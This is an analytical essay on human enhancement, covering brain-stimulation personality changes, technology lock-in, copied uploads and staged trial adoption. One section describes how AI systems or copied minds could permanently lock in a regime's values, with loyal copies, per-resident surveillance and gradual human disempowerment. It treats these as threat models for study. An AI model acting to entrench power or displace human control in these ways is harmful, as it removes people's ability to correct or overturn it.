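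Some studies give them reason to. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* reports on 40 patients who filled in personality questionnaires before surgery and again after three months of stimulation. Their scores for persistence fell, and relatives said they acted with less forethought. But the ethical debate has grown much faster than the evidence. *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, by Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, reviewed more than 1,535 articles. According to *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018), the review found significant evidence of a link in only 12.5 per cent of first-hand studies, and found that the relevant studies had no control group. Patients might change because their illness has improved, or because the improvement has upset their marriage or job, rather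 than because of the current.

Pugh and colleagues agree that such changes are fairly rare, but doubt that the cause matters much. A patient who becomes reckless has the same problem whether the current caused it directly or recovery did. The cause seems to matter even less in enhancement. If a person stopped caring about old friends because they could now think much faster, it would be little comfort to learn that the implant had directly changed only their thinking speed.

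The most reassuring study also had the best design for detecting value loss. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked Parkinson's patients before surgery which three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Many named cheerful ones, such as humour or friendliness. The patients and their care partners rated those characteristics before the operation and six and twelve months afterwards. At six months, the patients' ratings showed a clear increase in at least one characteristic for 23 of 49 patients and a clear decrease for only four. The partners' ratings gave 21 and four. The study had no untreated comparison group and excluded anyone with dementia. Still, the patients chose what to measure before surgery, and their partners' ratings provided a check on their later answers.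 Most tests of approval lack at least one of these safeguards.

Whether a change counts as damage also depends on why the patient had the operation. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* notes that doctors often regard a personality change as a side effect when they are treating movement disorders, but that it may be part of recovery when they are treating compulsions.

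In rare cases, deep brain stimulation also changes a patient's wishes. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient whose doctors switched on extra electrode contacts nine months after surgery. A week after he left hospital, his family reported that he was irritable and preoccupied with gambling. He refused to come back for an adjustment, and doctors saw him only after police had stopped him for dangerous driving. When they turned the device off, his movement problems returned at once but the mania continued. So an off switch may not make a device's effects reversible, because the patient may not want to use it and turning the device off may not undo the change.

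A Dutch patient faced the opposite situation (case published in 2004, cited in Leentjens and Horstkötter, 2017). With the stimulation on, he could move but was manic. With it off, he was mentally well but bedridden, and no setting in between worked. His doctors asked him to decide while the device was off, because they considered him competent then. His earlier self therefore made the decision, and chose to have the device on, knowing that he would be manic and live in a psychiatric hospital.

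*On/Off Discrepancies in medical decision making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) proposes using the reversibility of stimulation to give patients more control over such decisions. Pugh and colleagues note that this is easier with a drug, because its effects fade between doses and patients regularly get a view from outside the treatment, whereas someone with a stimulator normally decides about it while it is running. Gradual uploading would be worse still, since nobody could switch the old neurons back on once they had been removed.

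*Losing Meaning* reports that some patients feel alienated by their implants, and that a few have said they feel like a robot. Others come to feel that the device belongs to them. An Australian woman with severe epilepsy told Gilbert and other researchers that an implant that warned her of seizures had become part of who she was. She reluctantly had it removed after the company that made it ran out of money. Although the operation gave her back the brain she had started with, she felt she had lost part of herself.

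## How could a whole society end up on one path?

A whole society could end up on one path without anyone deciding that it should. Each person who gets a brain implant makes implants a little more useful to the next buyer and a little harder for everyone else to refuse. People who enhance themselves therefore also change their neighbours' choices, whereas Gandhi's pills changed only him. Economists' studies of how this happens with ordinary technologies give some idea of when a path becomes hard to leave.

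### A lead of twenty users

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the standard model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published its best-known version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses one technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person also gains an amount r for every earlier person who chose the same technology, perhaps because its makers improve it with practice.

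Someone who naturally prefers A gets a + r·n_A from choosing it and b + r·n_B from choosing B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier users. If m is the margin a − b, this person will choose B anyway when

n_B − n_A > m/r

In *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, Puffert gives an example in which technology A is initially worth 10 to these people and technology B is worth 8, so m = 2. Every ten earlier users of a technology add 1 to its value, so r = 0.1. These people therefore switch to B once it leads by more than 2/0.1 = 20 users.

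Until then, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, as if by a coin toss. Once either technology is 21 ahead, all later arrivals choose it. This is certain to happen eventually, and takes 441 arrivals on average (21 squared). Early luck matters a great deal, since if A happens to get 10 users ahead, it already has about a 74 per cent chance of winning.

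The outcome also gets harder to change as B's lead grows. When B is 21 ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.1 would bring back the people who naturally prefer A. When B is 500 ahead, it would take a subsidy of more than 48. Arthur concluded that small subsidies can't rescue a technology that has lost, but a large enough one could drive out the winner.

In that example neither technology is better for everyone, but Arthur also considered a case in which everyone has the same preferences and still ends up with the worse technology. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at only 4 but gains 0.3. The first person picks A because it is worth more at that point, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody starts on B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had chosen it instead. Something similar could happen if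 a quick way of enhancing people, such as linking them to an AI, drew away the money and volunteers that a slower but better method needed.

### How often does the worse technology win?

The economic historian Paul David made this kind of lock-in famous in 1985 with the QWERTY keyboard. Its inventors arranged the letters partly to stop early typewriters from jamming. Typing schools then happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY first, so offices bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. David argued that this kept out the Dvorak keyboard, which was designed in the 1930s for faster typing.

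Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments favouring Dvorak were dubious and cited studies that put its advantage at no more than 2 to 6 per cent, though the design expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 per cent. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY was close to the best layout for its time. Typewriters jammed when letters on neighbouring metal bars were typed one after the other. The 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have produced 146 such pairs with QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak.

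Liebowitz and Margolis also gave a general reason to doubt that bad technologies often win. If people can see that another option is better, somebody can make money by getting them to switch, for instance by selling the better product below cost at first. A poor choice should therefore last only when switching would cost more than it gained.

Britain's coal wagons are a difficult case for that view. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott, who found that replacing the small, outdated wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways couldn't save much until most of them had been replaced. Nobody replaced them until the government had nationalised both industries after the Second World War.

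Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that a much worse technology seldom survives for long when its users know it is worse and can act together. This is little reassurance about enhancement, because nobody can foresee what it will do to people's values, and those who have changed may not want to change back. Typists stuck with a bad keyboard still want to type quickly, so they might buy a better one, but people who no longer miss their old friendships wouldn't pay to restore them.

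### When refusing becomes expensive

Everyone in Arthur's model has to choose a new technology because their old equipment has worn out. People can usually keep the brain they have, so his model applies to enhancement only if something puts them at a disadvantage for keeping it, as competition could.

Suppose two lawyers share clients worth 20 a year. An implant would make either of them faster but less patient with her children, a loss each values at 3. If only one gets the implant, she wins 16 of the 20.

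| | Her rival has no implant | Her rival has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| She has no implant | 10 | 4 |
| She has an implant | 13 | 7 |

She is better off by 3 with the implant, whatever her rival does. Her rival reasons the same way, so they both freely choose it and end up with 7 each, when they would have been better off with 10 each if neither had it.

Competition doesn't always make people worse off. If the implants let the lawyers do so much good work that their clients were worth 30, each would end up with 12. The trap is worst when people compete for something in fixed supply, such as university places.

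Students may already be in a mild version of this situation. Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. One undergraduate said that nearly everyone in his pre-medical group used AI for most of their coursework because it left more time for internships. His reason matters more than the show of hands, which a few notorious cheats could explain. A student who does all the work without AI has less time for internships and may lose a place at medical school as a result.

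Sports authorities deal with a similar problem by banning drugs, and a profession could likewise ban implants. They can do this because one body writes the rules for all competitors. Countries have no such body, and a government that banned enhancement might worry about falling behind one that didn't.

### Uploads that outnumber everyone else

Uploads could change a society's values even if no individual's values changed, because software is easy to copy. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to lend her the price of a computer for a copy of herself, which could start work at once because it already knows the law. She will probably agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living after paying back the loan. If a few uploads reason like this, they will keep making copies until lawyers' wages fall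 to the lowest that any of them will accept.

Even if most uploads refused to be copied, the few who agreed could soon outnumber them. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 agree and that their number doubles every month. After ten months there would be 10,240 of them and 990 others, so they would make up 91 per cent of all uploads. The typical upload would then share whatever unusual values had made the original ten agree. Hanson expects such uploads to value life even when it is hard, to avoid spending time on anything that doesn't pay, and to see the deletion of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken party. He thinks they would rarely raise children, because an adult copy is a much better investment.

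Biological evolution also favours whoever leaves the most descendants, but it is slow. Bostrom (2009) points out that our instincts about having children are far from the ones that would spread our genes fastest, and that evolution takes many generations to change them. Copying uploaded minds could shorten a generation from decades to days.

Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" describes outcomes this competition could eventually produce. One is a population of workers who have lost humour, love, games and art because these don't raise output, and who do "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". Another is that people hand over one mental task after another to outside programs until nobody conscious is left. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* compares this to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to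 copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because shorter strands copied faster.

The comparison is incomplete. Spiegelman's RNA could lose its other parts because he had taken over their work. Uploads would still have to cooperate, invent things and please customers, and some human traits might help them do it, though nobody has shown that these would be the traits we care about most. Bayesian Investor, who doesn't share the fear, suggests in *Ems Evolve* (2017) that people sometimes use it as an excuse to oppose a world of uploads. Banning uploads wouldn't remove these pressures, because similar ones would act, more slowly, on enhanced people with living brains.

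Hanson's scenario also depends on uploads being the best workers available. He assumed that human-level AI would be harder to build than a copy of a brain, which no longer looks likely. If superhuman AI comes first, employers will have little reason to pay for millions of copies of a human lawyer. The copies would also be expensive, since present estimates suggest that each would need thousands of AI chips. The economic argument then applies mainly to AI systems, which companies already copy. A political version of the argument could still apply to uploads. If every copy had a vote, a rich upload could win a town's elections by filling the town with copies of itself.

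In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman explains why countries might find it hard to regulate copying. He describes groups of copies so loyal to one another that each would accept deletion for the group's sake. An employer could save a copy in its most alert state, run a duplicate for each short task and delete it afterwards, perhaps multiplying output several times. If one country allowed this and its economy began to double every few weeks, its rivals would have to do the same or risk domination. Such groups might also be more willing than ordinary people to start a war in which retaliation would kill 90 per cent of their own side, because they might see the loss only as hardware to rebuild.

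### Depending on one maker

The epilepsy patient who had to give up her implant when its maker ran out of money was not the only patient to lose a company's support. More than 350 blind people had a retinal implant called the Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight. A camera on a pair of glasses sent signals to 60 electrodes in the eye, which gave them crude sight, mostly flashes and edges of light. The company stopped supporting the device and, in 2020, laid off most of its staff. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in 2022 that one man whose doctors wanted to give him an MRI scan couldn't get the company's advice on whether it was safe with his implant. Another found a replacement for a broken processor through doctors and other patients.

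A brain implant's maker can be a great help to its users if it stays in business. In 2024, most of the electrode threads of Noland Arbaugh's Neuralink implant slipped out of place in his brain, and the company restored much of his control of a computer cursor by changing the software. But he could hardly have gone to a competitor for the repair.

A company with 350 implant users can abandon them, but if 35 million people needed one company's implants to do their jobs, a government would almost certainly rescue it. The rescue would protect the users and commit the country further to that company's hardware. Schools would teach with it, employers would design jobs around it, and anyone with another kind of implant would be at a disadvantage. This would meet the three conditions David identified for lock-in: parts that have to fit together, benefits that grow with the number of users, and investments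 that people can't easily undo.

A common supplier could also change a whole population at once. If it released an update that made users slightly less inclined to argue, few unaffected people might be left to notice.

### What would make it permanent?

The lock-in that Arthur describes usually ends. Britain eventually scrapped its coal wagons, and cars replaced horses. A path becomes permanent only when no one remains who both wants to leave it and can.

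In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares our society's values to molten glass, which people can still blow into many shapes until it cools. He fears that a single set of values could harden while we know little about which values are right. In a 2022 report called *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered whether advanced AI would make this technically possible. Past regimes have ended for reasons that AI or uploads might remove:

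| Why regimes have ended | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Founders die and their successors want something else | AI systems or uploads that keep the founders' values and never age |
| People forget or reinterpret the founding ideas | Exact digital copies, including minds that can explain what the founders meant |
| Soldiers and officials refuse to obey | Copies chosen for their loyalty |
| Rivals defeat the regime | Control of the whole world |

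Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that an institution of this kind could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. In his earlier paper, Shulman described how it could keep its staff's values from drifting by deleting each official after a short period of work and replacing them with a fresh copy of the same stored mind. A government could employ one such copy to watch each resident.

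These arguments are about what would be possible, and they depend on AI that reliably keeps the goals its makers gave it. Nobody knows how to guarantee that now. But solving this problem to make AI safe would also solve most of it for a would-be dictator.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, describes how people could lose control permanently without a dictator. Governments, companies and cultures serve us partly because they need us as taxpayers, soldiers, workers, customers and audiences. If machines filled these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve us, and our votes and purchases would count for less. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies might come to resemble some oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they hardly tax them. Each loss of influence would make the next harder to resist, since people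 with little economic power find it difficult to change the law.

Merging with the machines might not prevent this, because an employer would have little reason to pay for a person's human part if the machine part did nearly all the work.

### Does the order matter in the end?

Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, calls this "in a sense a denial of the path dependency of technology". For example, Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 19th century, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. If the conjecture is right, a society that adopted the wrong kind of enhancement first would sooner or later develop the right one as well, which seems to make ending up on one path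 less worrying.

The conjecture may be true, but it is about what a society could do rather than what it will want to do. A civilisation of uploads might know how to grow human bodies and raise children in them, and never want to. The conjecture also leaves open who will be alive when the missing technology arrives. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which could in principle have been invented before long sea voyages. Earlier vaccines would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas, but inventing them later did nothing for the people who had already died.

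If the order matters, people might try to change it by banning a technology until they are ready. Sandberg looked at many past bans and found none completely effective. They work best when the technology needs large and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority can enforce the rules. Most countries have banned human reproductive cloning, for instance, and hardly anyone seems to want it. Bans on recreational drugs have failed because many people want the drugs and small, hidden laboratories can make them.

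By these standards, governments could probably prevent the first human upload for a while, since scanning a brain would take thousands of microscopes. Once an upload existed, control would be much harder, because anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers could run it. Stopping that would be more like stopping illegal film-sharing than stopping someone from building a nuclear weapon. A ban would therefore be most useful before the first success, when it would also be hardest to persuade people that they needed one. Hanson opposed delay because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first uploads could multiply and run faster as soon as they appeared, leaving everyone else further behind.

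### Keeping several ways of life

In Arthur's model, two technologies can also share a market if the benefits of popularity eventually run out, or if users' circumstances differ enough. Cotton mills used two kinds of spinning machine until the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle more kinds of cotton. Enhanced and unenhanced people might similarly live side by side if they wanted different things and didn't have to compete for the same jobs.

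In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a political framework in which anyone can found a community, recruit willing members and set its rules. He argued that people disagree too much about the best life for any single community to suit them all. A community can be as strict as it likes, as long as its members can leave and it doesn't force itself on others. Under this framework, one town could forbid implants and another could require them.

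Nozick recognised that children are a problem for his framework, because they don't choose where they are born and need to learn about the alternatives. Enhancement adds another problem, since the framework relies on people being able to move in either direction. Someone from a town without implants could move to one that required them, but might never be able to return as the person they had been. Even a small one-way flow would add up. If 15 per cent of each generation left and the rest only replaced themselves, a community would shrink to a fifth of its size in ten generations.

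The Amish, who refuse many modern technologies, lose roughly that share of their children to the outside world. They have still grown to about 400,000 because they have large families. So a minority can hold out for a long time, although the Amish have the advantage that the people around them can't make copies of adults.

Other proposals would separate people physically. Clark's *Import AI 427* summarises an essay imagining that humanity splits into two groups after superintelligent AI has made everyone rich. Some people merge with machines and leave the planet, or upload themselves. The others stay on Earth unaugmented, and powerful machines watch over both groups. Unlike Bernal's unaltered majority, these people choose their group. But the essay assumes that somebody has already built superintelligent guardians that do what they should.

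### Could an unenhanced minority stay safe?

Hanson thinks a whole society could end up on one path and might even grow rich. Unenhanced people would lose their wages, but if they owned shares in the companies that lent to uploads, the income could more than make up for the loss. In *The Age of Em*, his later book about a society of emulations, humans live comfortably on its margins while most emulations work nearly all the time for wages close to subsistence.

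Unenhanced people could live comfortably and still have little influence. Suppose that they and the uploads start with equal wealth, and that the wealth of the unenhanced doubles every 20 years while that of the uploads doubles every year. After ten years the unenhanced would be 41 per cent richer but would own only about 0.14 per cent of the two groups' combined wealth. Their safety would then depend on other people continuing to respect their property.

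Hanson expects uploads to live peacefully alongside ordinary people. He says short people don't kill all the tall people tonight because they would have to wonder which group would be next, and because they have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommends that uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people. This argument is good for groups of similar ability, such as short and tall people, who need each other's work and could hurt each other badly in a fight. Neither would be true of uploads and unenhanced people after a few decades of growth.

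Leaving unenhanced people alone might also take few resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that had spread through the solar system could give up the whole planet and lose very little. The dangerous time would come earlier, when both groups still wanted the same land and electricity. And people have destroyed the habitats of many animals that would have been cheap to protect, usually because they were pursuing other goals.

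Hanson's advice also conflicts with the proposals for separation. A minority that lives among enhanced people gains friends and business partners who might defend it, but faces constant pressure to become like them. If it moves away, it can keep its customs more easily, but enhanced people have fewer reasons to care what happens to it. The Amish get some of the benefits of both, because they live apart in many ways but trade with their neighbours, and the courts of a much larger society protect them.

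An unenhanced minority would need a protector whose values didn't drift as the majority changed. Shulman suggests that copies of a stored mind could enforce a liberal constitution as easily as a tyranny. Such a guardian could protect the minority for a very long time. It would also be a form of lock-in, so people would have to get its rules right before they knew what either group would need.

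## When should a risky technology be tried on a small scale first?

A society should try a technology on a small scale first when it might do lasting harm, and when its effects on a few early users would reveal that harm while everyone else could still refuse it. A trial delays any benefits for most people. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm the technology could do and how reliably a trial would reveal it.

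### A 1 per cent trial

Suppose that people could use a new technology for two periods of ten years each. With probability p it is good, and each user gains 1 in each period. Otherwise each user suffers a permanent loss of 10, which stopping doesn't undo. If everyone adopts it at once, the average gain per person is

2p − 10(1 − p) = 12p − 10

Now suppose that only 1 per cent of people adopt it in the first period, and that their experience reveals whether it is good. If it is, the gain averaged over the whole population is 0.01 in the first period and 1 in the second, when everyone uses it. If it isn't, the other 99 per cent refuse it and the average loss is only 0.1. The trial is therefore worth

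1.01p − 0.1(1 − p) = 1.11p − 0.1

| Chance that the technology is good | Adopt everywhere at once | Run a trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −9.4 | −0.04 |
| 50% | −4.0 | 0.46 |
| 80% | −0.4 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 1.4 | 0.95 |

Permanently refusing the technology is worth 0. The trial is better than refusal whenever p, the probability that the technology is good, is above about 9 per cent, and better than adopting at once whenever p is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent. So even someone who is 90 per cent sure that the technology is good should want a trial.

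The 10/11 threshold would be the same if people went on using the technology for 50 periods, because the other 99 per cent would still lose only one period's benefit by waiting for the trial. If the trial took five periods, it would be the better choice only when p was below two-thirds. If people died while they waited, as they would with uploading, the loss from each period of delay could be far greater than 1.

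The averages also don't show who takes the risk. At p = 0.8, each person in the trial can expect to lose 0.4, while each person outside it can expect to gain 0.8. A fair trial therefore needs volunteers who understand this, preferably people with less to lose than most, such as patients whom no other treatment has helped.

### Trials that miss the harm

Real trials don't always reveal the truth. Suppose that if the technology is harmful, the trial detects this only with probability d, and that everyone adopts the technology after a trial that finds nothing wrong. The plan is then worth

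1.01p + (1 − p)(9.9d − 10)

At p = 0.8 this comes to 1.98d − 1.192, which is positive only if d is above about 0.6. If d is between 0.4 and 0.6, the trial is better than adopting at once but worse than doing nothing.

With d = 0.5, for example, a trial that finds no harm should raise your confidence in the technology from 80 to 89 per cent. But only one period of benefit is left after the trial, so you would need to be 91 per cent sure for adoption to be worth the risk. Refusing is the better choice whatever the trial finds, so there is no point in running it. If people treat the trial as proof of safety and adopt the technology anyway, they can expect to lose 0.2 each. A weak trial can therefore do more damage than no trial, by encouraging people who would otherwise have refused. A less reliable trial would be good enough if many periods of benefit remained.

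The size of a trial affects d. If a technology seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 1,000 people has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one victim, and a trial with 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. The length of the trial and what the researchers measure also affect d.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists thinking about dams and forests showed in 1974 that it can be better to put off an irreversible decision if more information is on its way, even when waiting has disadvantages (Arrow and Fisher, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*; Claude Henry). The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. In the worked example at p = 0.8, someone who had to decide once and for all would refuse the technology and gain nothing. Being able to run a reliable trial first is worth 0.79, which is the option value.

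The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that farmers could clear for crops. The income from crops is predictable, but nobody yet knows what the forest's plants and animals are worth. Once the farmers clear the forest, they can't bring it back. If they wait and it proves valuable, they can keep it and get 320 instead of 140. If it proves less valuable, they can clear it then and get 140 instead of 60. Conventional cost-benefit analysis compares only clearing now with preserving forever, so it tends to make clearing look better than it is.

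The law professor Cass Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, similarly compares precaution to paying a premium to keep the present state of things while new information comes in. The premium can be too high. Arrow and Fisher wrote that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Waiting is also worthless if nobody will learn anything in the meantime, and it can itself be irreversible. The OECD notes that people who delay action on global warming avoid spending money they can't recover, but also allow warming they can't undo.

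Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found that the principle holds well beyond the simple cases to which some economists had limited it, where a choice is all-or-nothing or each extra unit brings the same benefit. They also found that the two real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information people can get without going ahead from information they can get only by going ahead. A biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting any of it down, but an oil company can't be sure there is oil under the seabed until it drills. When people can learn only by going ahead, the case for going ahead on a small scale is stronger, though they still have to decide how much is enough.

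Brain enhancement needs both kinds of learning. Animal experiments can show whether an implant causes seizures, but only a person with a radically enhanced mind could find out whether they still love their children. So waiting until we know more won't settle the questions that matter most to critics of enhancement, because some of them can't be answered until somebody tries enhancement.

### Early control, late knowledge

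In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily control a technology early in its life, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". A small trial is an attempt to learn about the harms early, before employers, schools and investors depend on the technology.

Collingridge's own remedies went beyond trials. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list several, including keeping alternative technologies available, making systems that tolerate errors, and reducing the dogmatism of experts. He preferred many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure, because small units are easier to change. On that view, it would be a mistake for a society to depend on one company's brain implants, even if they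 had passed every trial.

Genus and Stirling also point out how much Collingridge valued openness in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted utopian reformers, who try to build a whole society from a blueprint, with piecemeal reformers, who change one institution at a time, such as health insurance, and look for mistakes. If a small reform fails, it does limited damage and people can correct it. They can also learn more from it, because when everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. This second reason applies to enhancement too. If a whole population got implants, AI assistants and longer lives in the same decade, and then became lonelier, it would have no unchanged group to compare itself with.

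Other writers start from the fact that companies already experiment on the public. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, asks why Apple could launch the iPhone in 2007 with little outside scrutiny when a new cancer drug would have needed about a decade of trials, even though nobody knew what either would do. In 2016, the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed judging such launches by standards adapted from medical research. His 16 conditions include monitoring, the ability to stop, the consent of the people exposed, and increasing the scale deliberately. The textbook adds that participants should be able to withdraw. This is hard to do with any technology that alters the brain, since the mania patient did not return to his old self when his doctors switched off his stimulator.

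Collingridge may have been too pessimistic about technology in general. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that industrial countries have controlled most technological risks fairly well since he wrote. New factories and cars usually cause harm through known pollutants, so regulators can limit emissions without understanding each new machine. Nuclear power and aviation are much more complex, but a few expert organisations run them and can build in layers of protection. The article finds that regulators are least successful when the cause of harm is new, when the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is hard to define. All three are true of radical enhancement.

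### How fast should everyone else follow?

After a successful trial, a society could let everyone adopt a technology at once or let it spread gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this for technologies such as generative AI, which many parts of an economy can use. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will turn out to be disastrous, and sectors that have switched may be unable to switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they should think it. If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were coming, then

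dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the example, the probability that a disaster is coming (μ) starts at 20 per cent, and such a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive (λ = 0.05). If nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, μ has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first, and the others should follow slowly and then faster. If half of the sectors cannot switch back, a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

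If a technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement can justify slower adoption because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more powerful technology does proportionately more damage when it goes wrong. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

Firms left to themselves would adopt a risky technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by letting less dangerous sectors adopt the technology freely while barring the others until a set date. A similar rule for enhancement might allow memory implants for people with dementia long before it allowed them for presidents and judges.

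The exact number of decades shouldn't be taken seriously, since it depends on guesses about risk and damage. It matters more that the model assumes people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who use the technology, so if a tenth of the population uses it, a harm has a one in ten chance of being discovered.

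This can justify adopting a technology that looks like a bad bet. Suppose that it brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful version also does damage of 10 in each period, and that people can stop using it at any time. On the odds alone, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 10 per cent. If using it everywhere for one period would reveal the truth, they should adopt it when the chance is as high as 18 per cent, because they can drop it afterwards if it proves harmful and keep it if it doesn't. Gans's conclusions for the first period, compared with a regulator who can't learn anything, are:

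| | People can go back | People can't go back |
|---|---|---|
| Harms appear only in real use | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| A laboratory can find the harms | No change | Optimists should slow down, pessimists shouldn't change |

Here, an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology based on current evidence. The right-hand column seems to fit radical enhancement better, because people may not want to reverse it even if they can.

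In the worked example, a trial with 1 per cent of the population reveals everything, whereas in Gans's model it has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for anything in between. If a certain number of users would be sure to reveal the truth, a trial with a fraction s of that number reveals it with probability s^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so early users add more to the probability than later ones. If certainty needs the whole population and α is 0.1, a 1 per cent trial has a 63 per cent chance of revealing the truth, which is just enough to make it worthwhile when p = 0.8. If α is 0.5, the chance is only 10 per cent.

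Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator first decide whether to release a technology at once or require a test on a limited group, and then, after any test, decide whether to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to taxing the expected harm, because developers tend to be more optimistic than the public and regulators can't see what developers really believe. More than 50 financial regulators already let firms try products on a limited number of customers. The paper cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a recent example of a company choosing to do this itself.

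### Thalidomide and the missing trial

In October 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a safe sedative. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women, often for nausea. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned that it seemed to be causing shortened or missing limbs in newborns, and the company withdrew it within days. By then it had injured more than 10,000 babies, including several thousand in West Germany and 17 in the United States, which had more than three times West Germany's population.

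Americans owe that difference largely to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration. She received the application to sell the drug in September 1960, thought the evidence of safety was poor, and kept asking for more. Reports of nerve damage in adults especially worried her. No one yet knew about the birth defects.

Nobody in America ran a careful test of the drug, though people often tell this story as a victory for careful testing. The company that wanted to sell it there gave tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. The company called this research, but many of the doctors kept no proper records and many of the patients didn't know the drug was experimental. Delay protected Americans because other countries had used the drug first. In effect, it was tested on West German families without their consent.

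A proper trial of thalidomide could have been very small. The drug damages a baby's limbs only if the mother takes it during a particular two weeks or so early in pregnancy, but the risk is then at least 20 per cent by most estimates. If 20 women had taken it during those weeks, there would have been a 99 per cent chance of at least one injured baby (1 − 0.8²⁰). The injuries are otherwise so rare that two or three cases would have been alarming. A trial on 20,000 men would not have detected this harm. In the worked example's terms, d depended almost entirely on whom the researchers included and whether they waited for the births.

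Refusing to approve thalidomide in 1960 also kept the option of using it later. The same American agency approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women.

### Lobotomy and the wrong measurements

Lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain's frontal lobes, began on a small scale. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz and a surgeon colleague operated on 20 psychiatric patients in 1935 and 1936. Moniz reported that seven had recovered, seven had improved and six were unchanged, but he had followed some of them for only a few weeks. Surgeons later performed the operation on about 40,000 people in the United States and 17,000 in Britain. Moniz shared a Nobel Prize in 1949.

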